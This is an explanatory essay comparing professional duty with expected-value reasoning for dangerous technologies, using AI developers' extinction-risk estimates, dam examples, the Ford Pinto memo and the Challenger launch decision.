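# Professional duty and expected-value reasoning in the development of dangerous technologies

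## Duty and expected value as two ways to judge a dangerous project

Professional duty and expected-value reasoning are two ways of deciding whether a dangerous technology should go ahead. Someone who reasons by expected value weighs each possible result by its likelihood and chooses the option with the best total. Someone who reasons from duty first asks whether the people doing the work, given their role, may treat others this way at all. The difference became a public matter in September 2026. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He kept working there, and Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) notes this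 alongside the company's race to build the systems Hubinger fears.

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle whether AI developers may continue. Passengers who refuse a bad plane can take another one, whereas many people who build advanced AI think the world will get something worse if they stop. Whether they may continue depends partly on whether they're right, and partly on whether being right would be enough to justify continuing.

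### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the value of one outcome and p₁ is its probability if the decision-maker takes the option. The probabilities add up to 1. Maximising expected value means calculating it for every available option, including doing nothing, and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

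Suppose a river authority is considering a dam. If the dam holds, the valley gains water and power worth 500 units of value. If it fails, the flood causes harm, including deaths, worth −10,000. Leaving the river alone is worth 0. With a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the dam's expected value is (0.99 × 500) + (0.01 × −10,000), which is 495 − 100, or 395, so by expected value the authority should build. With a 1 in 20 chance of failure, the expected value is 475 − 500, or −25, so it should leave the river alone.

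Now add a thicker dam that costs 50 units more and fails only 1 time in 1,000. Its expected value is 499.5 − 10 − 50, or 439.5, which beats the 395 of the cheaper dam. So the authority should reject the cheaper dam even though it was better than no dam. (People who defend a risky project by comparing it with nothing at all have often done half the sum.)

Expected-value reasoning often favours the cautious option, even when a bolder one would certainly have turned out better, so it isn't a standing argument for going ahead. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a doctor choosing among three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will bring some relief. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is a lethal poison, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She knows for certain that one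 of them would do better than A. She should still prescribe A, because an even chance of cure or death has a terrible expected value when the illness is a rash.

Critics of this way of reasoning often mistake it for utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is the view that welfare, understood as pleasure, happiness or something else, is what is good, and that people should produce as much of it as they can. The formula above doesn't specify what is good. Its values can stand for knowledge or friendship as easily as pleasure, and they needn't be selfish. A parent who would rather die than lose a child has preferences that fit the formula. Some theorists also count respect for rights among the goods to maximise, a position that Larry Alexander and Michael Moore describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007).

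A utilitarian doesn't have to maximise expected value, and can instead judge acts by what actually happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. The owners don't reinforce it, and the load gets across. A utilitarian who judges by actual outcomes has to call that decision right. Most people find this absurd, which is one reason to take probabilities into account. But because utilitarianism and expected-value reasoning are separate, an objection to one may not apply to the other.

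Engineers routinely use expected-value reasoning. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, all the major variants of technological risk analysis rest on a single expected-utility model. In many technical fields, "risk" now means probability times severity, a usage that Hansson traces to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. The same engineers also sign codes of ethics, so they face the dispute in their own work when the calculation and the code conflict.

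### Constraints and professional duties

A deontological constraint is a moral limit on how one may treat others that holds even when breaking it would do more good. In *Deontology*, Piers Rawling gives the example of an angry mob that you could calm by killing one innocent person, which would save many other innocent people. Someone who cares only about results may think you should do it, but a deontologist may reply that you must not, whatever the consequences.

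Deontologists disagree about how firm such limits are. Absolutists hold that no amount of good could justify the killing, while threshold deontologists hold that it could be justified if enough were at stake, perhaps if thousands would otherwise die. Rawling explains the difference by the strength of the reason not to kill, which is infinite for the absolutist and finite on the threshold view, though still greater than the value at stake in ordinary cases. The disagreement matters a great deal when the subject is extinction, because both the harms and the hoped-for benefits are then far beyond any threshold that philosophers usually discuss.

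A professional duty is an obligation that comes with a role. Everybody is under the constraint against killing the innocent, but few people besides a bridge's engineer are obliged to inspect its bolts. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the word "constraint" for restrictions that don't come from our special relationships to others, so a professional duty isn't a constraint in their sense and looks more like the obligation a person has after making a promise.

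In *Engineering Existential Risks*, Mitcham (2021) calls the duty to protect public safety, health and welfare the fundamental canon of engineers' professional ethics. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Michael Davis that ties such a duty closely to the engineer's role. Davis considered Yucca Mountain, the proposed American store for nuclear waste, whose designers had to plan unusually far ahead. He reasoned that engineering works need engineers to run them, so engineers can plan only a little beyond the time for which they can expect competent successors, which he put at two or three generations. Past that point people may still plan, even successfully, "but not as engineers". He concluded that today's engineers should refuse such a project.

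Davis's conclusion rests on what an engineer can competently vouch for, not on an estimate of how many people the waste store would harm. An expected-value reasoner will object that the waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so refusing also has consequences. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't quite answer Davis's argument.

People disagree about where a professional duty gets its authority, and the answer affects when the duty gives way. One defence of the engineer's duty appeals to its results: bridges are safer when engineers follow the duty than when each of them weighs the harms and benefits again under pressure from a client. On that defence, the duty yields when breaking it would clearly do more good, though a sensible defender will add that engineers under pressure are poor judges of when that is. The duty may instead rest on a promise. The public lets engineers build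 things that it can't check for itself, and in return they promise to put its safety first. Only the public can then release an engineer from the duty. She can't set it aside because she has found something better to do, just as a borrower can't keep the money because he has a better use for it.

The duty may instead be an agreement within the profession. Each engineer turns down unsafe work on the understanding that the others will too, so that no client can get it done by finding a laxer engineer. This gives engineers a strong reason to refuse, but it applies only to those who are party to the agreement. People who build AI come from several fields, and they can fairly ask whether anyone ever made such an agreement on their behalf.

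### Exposing other people to risk

Most dangerous projects impose risk without anyone intending harm. Imposing risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Hansson compares throwing a brick down at someone with throwing a brick off a high building without checking who is below. Both are wrong, but in different ways, and the difference isn't obviously one of probability. It also matters whether the people below chose to be there. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the risks of a liquefied-gas plant, which mostly fall on people who didn't choose them, with those of a fatty diet, which mostly fall on people who did.

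In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a person's right not to be killed also includes a right not to have their chance of dying increased. A right against any increase at all would be unworkable because, as Hansson observes, nobody could then drive a car in a town where other people live. D'Alessandro (2024) argues similarly in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that, because every action contributes to some harm in expectation, a machine that could never harm anyone in any way might not be able to act at all.

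A duty not to endanger people can't require reducing the risk to zero, and engineers have never worked as if it did. They make a bridge strong enough for two or three times the heaviest load they expect, then open it to traffic even though some risk remains. The duty can forbid taking a large risk of killing someone, or a smaller one without good reason.

The defender of duty must then decide where to draw the line between permissible and impermissible risks. Hansson thinks that any plausible line will have to mention probabilities or the size of the benefits, and that a deontological theory can't derive either from its own principles. Nozick had already seen that a probability cut-off would look arbitrary in a tradition that counts even the theft of a penny as a violation. Hansson suggests starting from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and allowing exceptions where people exchange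 risks on fair terms. Drivers may expose one another to risk, for example, because the permission is mutual and they all benefit from having roads. Farmers who live below a dam and get none of its water or power have no such exchange with the people who built it. This approach doesn't set a numerical threshold, but it adds other criteria: who gains, who bears the danger, and whether the arrangement benefits those exposed.

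The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action when there are grounds to suspect serious harm, even if nobody has yet proved it likely. In Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective protective measures.

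### Where the two approaches agree and where they part

In ordinary work, the two approaches nearly always lead to the same decision. Rawling notes that in everyday cases, breaking a constraint does not maximise the good anyway. In a standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. Alexander and Moore stipulate that the killing has no other consequences, because only then is the example a problem for people who judge actions by their results. In a real hospital, the news would get out and patients would stay away, so both a surgeon who calculated properly and one who never thought of calculating would leave the healthy patient alone.

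People also calculate risks badly. Suppose a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion if the failures are independent, but a single fire or botched maintenance job could disable all three. Hansson uses this case to explain why engineers rely on simple rules, such as installing separate barriers and leaving wide margins of strength, which also protect against dangers whose probability nobody has been able to estimate. Anyone who wants the best expected result and knows how often such calculations go wrong has good reason to adopt the same rules.

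The two approaches disagree when a large risk comes with a still larger benefit. If the first dam's benefit rises from 500 units to 200,000 and the harm of a flood stays at −10,000, the dam has a positive expected value even with a 95% chance of failure (10,000 − 9,500 = 500). Under expected-value reasoning, a large enough benefit can outweigh any chance of disaster short of certainty, as long as the harm is finite. An engineer with a duty to the people downstream would have refused to build the dam at a much lower chance of failure.

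Hansson gives a smaller example of the same point. Many people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die together. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so if every death counts equally and the deaths add up, that preference is a mistake. A defender of expected value can answer that the deaths needn't add up this way, since losing a whole community may be worse than the same number of scattered deaths. That's a good answer, and it's stronger for extinction, which also ends everything that would have come afterwards. But it changes the values that go into the sum, and a large enough benefit can still outweigh them. D'Alessandro holds that an AI with a non-trivial chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale is unsafe on anyone's view. Defenders of duty and of expected value can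 both agree that it is unsafe and still disagree about whether anyone may build it.

Duty and expected value also treat consent differently. Suppose someone must either expose one person to a 90% chance of death or expose each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the plain sum favours exposing the one person. The sum doesn't depend on whether that person agreed. One could count a violation of someone's rights as a bad outcome in itself, but Hansson argues that this still misses something, because the wrong of risking someone else's life isn't a property of any of the outcomes. It is present even when everyone survives. Requiring everyone's actual agreement would be too strict, however, since it would give each resident of a town a veto over every driver.

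The hardest cases are those in which someone else would take the risk anyway. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. A rival can reverse the verdict of an expected-value calculation. The dam with a 1 in 20 chance of failure scored −25, so by that measure nobody should have built it. But suppose that a careless contractor will otherwise build one with a 1 in 10 chance of failure, which scores 450 − 1,000, or −550. Expected value now favours the careful contractor going ahead. It does so even if there is only a 5% chance that the careless one would build, because 5% of −550 is −27.5, which is still worse than −25.

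Many deontologists would reject that conclusion. On the most familiar versions of their view, as Alexander and Moore describe them, a person may not do a forbidden thing even to prevent others from doing more of the same. Alexander and Moore note that some deontologists allow an exception for hastening a death that is about to happen anyway, so a rescuer may cut the rope when a falling climber is dragging him over the edge. A developer who claimed this exception would be relying on a prediction about what other people will choose to do, which the developer's own choices may affect, whereas the climber is already falling. The contractor's calculation depends on a similar prediction, since it assumes that the careful dam will replace the careless one. If the rival instead moves to the next river and builds faster because of the competition, the region ends up with both dams.

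## The Ford Pinto: putting a price on deaths

The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford sold in North America between 1970 and 1980. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it onto a row of exposed bolts and tear it open. After the Pinto was already on sale, Ford's staff calculated that burn deaths in a different kind of accident would cost less than an $11 repair to each car. The familiar version of the story mistakenly treats this calculation as the reason Ford's managers left the Pinto's tank alone.

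### The sum in the memo

E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby wrote the calculation in 1973, in an internal Ford memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires after crashes. They compared the cost of design changes that would reduce leaks with the value of the harm those changes would prevent. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints their figures, which multiply out like this:

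| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.53 million |
| Changes to cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Changes to light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
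| Total cost | | | $137.5 million |

Grush and Saunby put the total benefit at $49.5 million and the total cost at $137 million. The cost was about 2.8 times the benefit, so on these numbers the changes weren't worth making. Preventing deaths accounts for nearly three-quarters of the benefit, so the result depends mainly on the $200,000 assigned to each death. With the other figures unchanged, the changes would break even if each death were valued at about $689,000.

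### What the memo was for

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in a 1991 article called *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), from a website critical of such lawsuits, summarises his findings. The memo covered American cars in general and dealt with rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It was meant for federal regulators and used a value for a life taken from the regulators' own documents. It didn't consider what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits.

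Readers can check the main point without relying on a critic of litigation. *Mother Jones* helped make the memo notorious, but the heading on the magazine's own reprint refers to the "Static Rollover Test" in a federal safety standard. The table also covers 12.5 million vehicles, far too many to be Pintos. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), the government expected the 1978 recall of the Pinto and its near-twin, the Mercury Bobcat, to involve 1.4 million. The older account persists, however. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015), a leading defender of cost-benefit analysis, still describes the memo as a study of whether to move the Pinto's tank and says the $200,000 came from court awards.

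Schwartz also thought the car was fairly ordinary. As *Polishing up the Pinto* reports, he cited a trial exhibit that gave the Pinto 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, against 7.3 for small cars generally. For deaths in rear-end fires, the accident that made the car infamous, a Ford analysis put the Pinto's rate at 2.74 and that of comparable cars at 2.24. Schwartz warned against relying on this second comparison. The comparable cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no tank at the back, and that makes the Pinto look worse. But the Pinto figures also included later cars that Ford had modified, which makes the original design look better. The Pinto may well have been about as safe as its rivals overall but worse in rear-end fires, which were what mattered in court.

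### What the court decided

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with burns over his entire body. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal rejected Ford's appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, in an opinion by Tamura (1981).

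The 1973 memo can't have guided the decision to sell Gray that car, because Ford built the car in October 1971. The evidence about that decision came from Ford's crash tests and the cost of making the tank safer. Ford had crashed Pintos at about 21 miles per hour and found that the tank ruptured, when the government was proposing that cars withstand 20 miles per hour without a significant leak. Tamura listed remedies that cost between $1.80 and $9.95 per car. A $15.30 package of changes would have kept the tank safe in a collision of 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray.

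Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew all this and went ahead to save money. A report from an April 1971 meeting, also shown to the jury, recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit the tanks of all Ford's cars with protective "flak suits" or rubber bladders, at $4 to $8 each.

An appeal court has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won, and Ford disputed much of it. Ford's lawyers argued that Copp had lost his job for absences and poor work, not for speaking out about safety. Witnesses also disagreed about whether the bladder was feasible. But Copp's successor admitted that the crash results had gone to his superiors, so the jury didn't have to rely on Copp's testimony alone to decide what the managers knew.

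The April 1971 report is more damaging to Ford than the famous memo by Grush and Saunby, which at least included the burned passengers in its calculation. As Tamura described it, the report covered what the new standard would cost Ford and what Ford would save by waiting. That isn't cost-benefit analysis, because it leaves out the benefit of acting.

### Whether the price was too low

Economists now use a different method from the memo's to value deaths. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and each would pay $900 to remove it. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. That $9 million is the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk. Economists mostly estimate it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Viscusi puts the American average at about $9 million, and the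 US Department of Transportation used $9.2 million in 2014.

At that value, preventing 180 deaths is worth $1.66 billion. Prices rose a little more than fivefold between 1973 and 2014, so the $137.5 million cost becomes about $730 million. The benefit is now more than twice the cost, even without counting injuries, so the analysis favors the design changes instead of rejecting them. It would still favor them if they prevented only 80 deaths. A more recent official value would lead to the same conclusion, because the value rises with incomes as well as prices.

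The memo's low price was a serious mistake, and not only by the standards of a richer country four decades later. Viscusi's own estimate in the early 1980s was $3 million, or roughly $1.4 million in 1973 prices, which is twice the break-even figure. An expected-value reasoner can condemn the mistake without giving up the method. If Schwartz was right about where the memo's figure came from, the regulators made the mistake first.

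### Buyers who didn't know and passengers who didn't choose

Even a correct price on deaths wouldn't have excused hiding the danger from buyers. Viscusi argues that a company which uses the value of a statistical life will make the choices its customers would make if they were fully informed and could pay more for a safer car. Pinto buyers weren't fully informed, because they hadn't seen the crash tests that Ford's managers had. Some might have bought the car anyway, some might have paid $15.30 for a safer one, and others might have gone to Chevrolet, whose Vega passed rear-end leak tests that the Pinto failed. Ford made that choice for them, and they couldn't consent to the risk because they didn't know about it.

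The people who saved money weren't always the people in danger. Spread over 12.5 million vehicles, the memo's figures come to, per vehicle, $11 saved and about a 1 in 69,000 chance of someone burning to death. A buyer who drives alone gets both the saving and the risk, if the company passes the saving on in a lower price. Richard Grimshaw, a child in someone else's car, got only the risk. An economist could reply that everybody sometimes rides in other people's cars, so the gains and dangers even out over a lifetime. That's plausible for ordinary road risks, and close to the fair exchange that Hansson thinks can justify them, but it's much less convincing for a defect in one model that only the manufacturer knows about.

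### Putting any price on a life

Many people object to the $200,000 because they object to putting any price on a life. The usual defence is that nobody can avoid setting one. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, argues that any society has to make decisions about resources that "at least implicitly value life". The government's proposed leak test, for example, would have required cars to pass at 20 miles per hour in 1972 and 30 from 1973. A tank above the rear axle would have been safe at 50 or more. Whoever chose 30 accepted that some people would die in faster collisions. Dividing the cost of the safer tank by the number of those deaths would give the implied price of a life.

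People who refuse to put a price on life can also end up undervaluing it. In 1982 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed a rule on warning workers about hazards. Its officials thought lives too sacred to value, so they counted only lost earnings and medical bills for each death. On that basis the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. According to Viscusi, who was called in to settle the dispute, his figure of $3 million per death was about ten times higher. With it the benefits exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

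Viscusi gives a similar example from General Motors, which sold cars with an ignition switch that could turn off while the car was moving. In 2007 the company put the cost of a recall at about $100 million, and there is no evidence that anyone there estimated what it would save. Valued at $9.2 million each, the 124 deaths that GM had acknowledged by 2015 come to $1.14 billion. That figure partly relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2007 knew the final toll, but preventing just the 13 deaths that GM admitted in 2014 would have been worth about $120 million, enough to justify the recall.

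These examples make a good case for doing the calculation, but they don't show that its result should settle the matter, and the agencies don't always let it. Estimates of what people will pay for safety vary with income. The median estimate for India is about $1.4 million, against $7 million for the United States. Taken literally, the method would count a poor person's death for less than a rich person's. American agencies generally use one average for everybody. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried an analysis that valued people over 65 at 37% less than younger people, the public was outraged and the agency dropped it. This commitment to equal treatment is a moral limit that the agencies place on the calculation, not a result of the wage data.

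### Whether jurors punish the calculation

If pricing lives is wrong in itself, we would expect people to punish a company for doing it even when it does it well. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on 489 jury-eligible American adults. Each considered a car accident case. The cases differed in whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and, if so, what kind of analysis it had done.

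A sound analysis did not protect the company. In the published abstract, Viscusi says only that it didn't make punitive damages less likely, but in the working paper he wrote that such analyses made them more frequent. Both versions report that mock jurors punished a company more heavily when it had put a higher value on life. They seem to have treated that value as a starting point. To send a message, a juror might award $2 million against a company that valued life at $1 million, but something like $10 million against one that used $7 million. A carmaker that corrected the memo's mistake and still decided against a repair could therefore expect to pay larger punitive damages.

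MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, wasn't surprised, given the outcry over the Pinto. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, doubted that such results show jurors making a mistake. He was reviewing a book of jury experiments, partly sponsored by ExxonMobil, that included another by Viscusi. In that experiment, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on a faulty cargo door. The four versions ranged from a 1 in 10 chance of $15,000 in damage to a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that would kill 290 people, but the expected loss was always $1,500. At least 95% of participants wanted punitive damages when people had died, compared with 74% to 78% when only property was lost. Among judges who read the version with 290 deaths, 69% wanted punitive damages.

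Feigenson suggests that jurors may think a company should take any practicable precaution unless the burden is out of proportion to the risk. This is much like the gross-disproportion test that some safety regulators use. A person can hold that view and still count costs. For example, anyone willing to spend three times the expected benefit would have approved the changes in the Ford memo, even with each life valued at $200,000.

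Jurors may also be punishing the company for what it knew. American judges commonly tell juries to consider whether a defendant was aware of the danger, and a written analysis proves that it was. Viscusi worries that this discourages companies from studying risks. He suspects, without direct evidence, that this is why General Motors told its staff never to write words such as "defect", "dangerous" or "safety". He proposes keeping an analysis out of court if it properly showed that a repair wasn't worth its cost. That would protect honest analysts, but it could also hide from the jury dangers that a company knew about and hadn't told its customers about.

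Ford's engineers already had a rule that didn't require them to put a value on a life. Tamura wrote that when a prototype failed the fuel-leak test, the industry's standard of care was to redesign and retest it. Somebody still had to choose the speed of the test, which meant accepting some deaths. But an engineer who followed the rule wouldn't reopen that choice just because Ford was in a rush and wanted to sell the car for no more than $2,000.

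## The Challenger launch: what an engineer's code requires

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather, and four of the company's managers had overruled them. The two sides argued about whether the evidence was good enough to stop a launch, and neither tried to put a price on the crew's lives. One of the four managers was also an engineer, and he had to choose whether to act as an engineer or as a manager.

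### The seals and the cold

Each booster came in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. When the booster lit, the pressure inside opened a small gap in the joint, and the rubber had to spring back within a fraction of a second to close it. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal, and one at 75°F (24°C) lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C), the ring still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

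The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that people had worried about these joints for years. Since 1982 NASA had listed the seal as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On a flight in January 1985, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas got past two of the main seals and blackened the grease behind them. That July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The same month Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

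### The night of 27 January

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a conference call with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. They went through their charts, and Lund concluded that NASA shouldn't launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, stood by his engineers and then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

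The five minutes became thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

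Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. The Presidential Commission estimated that the joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C).

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening the company was trying to prove that they weren't, and it couldn't. He didn't notice the reversal until some days later.

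The switch in the burden of proof mattered so much because the evidence was thin. When NASA's staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the whole explanation. NASA officials said afterwards that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. With such thin evidence, the shuttle would wait if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, but fly if Thiokol had to show that it was dangerous. More work could not have produced proof of the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, observed that five of the six joints held the next morning, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

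The engineers had better evidence than they showed. People on the call compared only the flights on which the rings had been damaged, which were scattered fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. The rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against cold, since NASA had also changed its leak tests over the years in a way that made damage more common. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, cites the statistician Edward Tufte's view that showing all the flights would probably have led to a different decision.

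Expected-value reasoning compares the options using the best probabilities available, however rough, and places no burden of proof on either side. Suppose that waiting for a warmer day does 1 unit of harm and losing the shuttle and crew does 10,000. Launching in the cold is then worthwhile only if the cold adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and nobody on the call could have defended such a low figure for seals that had never flown below 53°F. Mulloy had some reason to think waiting would do more harm, because a 53°F minimum would apply to later launches too, and he complained that it might ground the shuttle until April. But even if that made waiting fifty times as harmful, the cold would have to add less than a 1 in 200 chance. A careful calculation would therefore have led to the same decision as an engineer's duty, which was to delay the launch.

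A similar reversal happened a few hours later over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew, told NASA managers it couldn't assure them that it was safe to fly. The managers didn't take this as a refusal. The ice played no part in the accident, but the commission thought NASA had again seemed to want a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove that it was safe.

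### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. Under the first canon of the NSPE code, last revised in July 2019, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This is the paramountcy clause. Other rules support it:

- **Competence.** Engineers may take on only work for which their education or experience qualifies them.
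- **Candour.** Their reports must be truthful and include all relevant information, and they must tell an employer when they think a project won't succeed.
- **Notification.** If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate".

Boisjoly did most of what today's rules require. He told his employer, repeatedly and with evidence. He went no further because, as he testified, he believed that managers are entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide. The notification rule requires more. The launch director, James Thomas, told the commission that he wouldn't have launched had he known about the temperature problem, and neither he nor the two NASA officials above the booster managers in the launch chain had heard of Thiokol's objections. But the code forbids engineers to reveal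 an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code authorises it. A warning to the right authority would fall under that exception, but an engineer in Utah would have had to work out, on the night before the launch, who that authority was.

Thiokol's managers did worse on candour. They sent NASA a recommendation to launch without making clear that their engineers still opposed it.

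The first code of the American Society of Civil Engineers, adopted in 1914, covered only how engineers should treat clients and one another, according to ASCE (2007). Under a joint code published in 1947, engineers were to have "due regard" for the public's life and health, as quoted by PDHengineer, a training company. ASCE adopted "hold paramount" in 1976. The change matters to the dispute between duty and expected value because an engineer can give safety due regard while weighing it against cost and schedule, but if safety is paramount, the engineer can't trade it away simply because the schedule matters a great deal.

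The societies were under pressure when they rewrote their codes. Until then the codes had largely protected engineers from one another. Nearly all the changes that NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* lists between 1961 and 1979 concern matters such as bidding, advertising, commissions and strikes. In 1975 the Department of Justice told ASCE that it meant to sue over three of its rules as restraints on competition, and ASCE (2011) adds that a series of scandals had shaken public confidence in engineers. Even if the societies wrote the new first canon as public relations, to restore trust, it is still a promise that the public can hold engineers to.

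Most engineering societies now use similar wording. NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics* (2019) lists a duty in the aerospace engineers' code to hold public safety paramount and to report violations of that duty to the proper authority. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), revised in 2020, also commits members to hold public safety paramount and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

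The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computing professionals, is worded differently. In its preamble, quoted in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber et al., 2020), the ACM asks members to reflect on the wider effects of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". Members should avoid harm, but the ACM allows for systems that cause harm intentionally if the harm is ethically justified. The ACM also accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary when leaders ignore a danger, whereas the IEEE simply has members disclose the danger. These provisions leave more room for weighing harms against benefits. But the ACM is stricter than the engineers on one point. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them as people use it, or not deploy it at all.

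### Why one engineer's refusal depends on the others

Michael Davis, in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, used Lund's decision to argue that a professional duty rests on an agreement among colleagues. If an engineer objects only on grounds of personal conscience, her employer can treat her scruples as a handicap and replace her. But if she objects as an engineer, under a rule that engineers generally accept, her employer should expect the same objection from her replacement.

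Suppose a client can approach ten engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of approving an unsafe design. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a code brings each engineer's chance down to 1%, that chance falls to about 10%. Every engineer benefits from working under less pressure, so Davis thinks each owes it to the others to comply, even if they never signed anything. In *Ethics and engineering*, he imagines the profession's answer to someone who never promised: "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

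On this account, Lund should have kept his engineering hat on. Thiokol already had managers to consider what NASA wanted. It had a vice-president for engineering so that someone senior would represent the engineering view, and Lund learned nothing new about the seals by changing hats. A defender of Lund might reply that a company whose engineers could veto anything would never finish anything. That is a reasonable objection to an engineering veto over most decisions, but not over whether a part would hold with seven people on board.

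Agreements not to undercut colleagues can also serve the people who make them. NSPE once banned its members from competing on price, and defended the ban before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and compromise safety (NSPE, 2026). In 1978 the Court rejected this argument, which is close to Davis's but applied to fees. However, a ban on price competition raises engineers' incomes whether or not it makes anyone safer, while an engineer who refuses dangerous work usually loses money by it.

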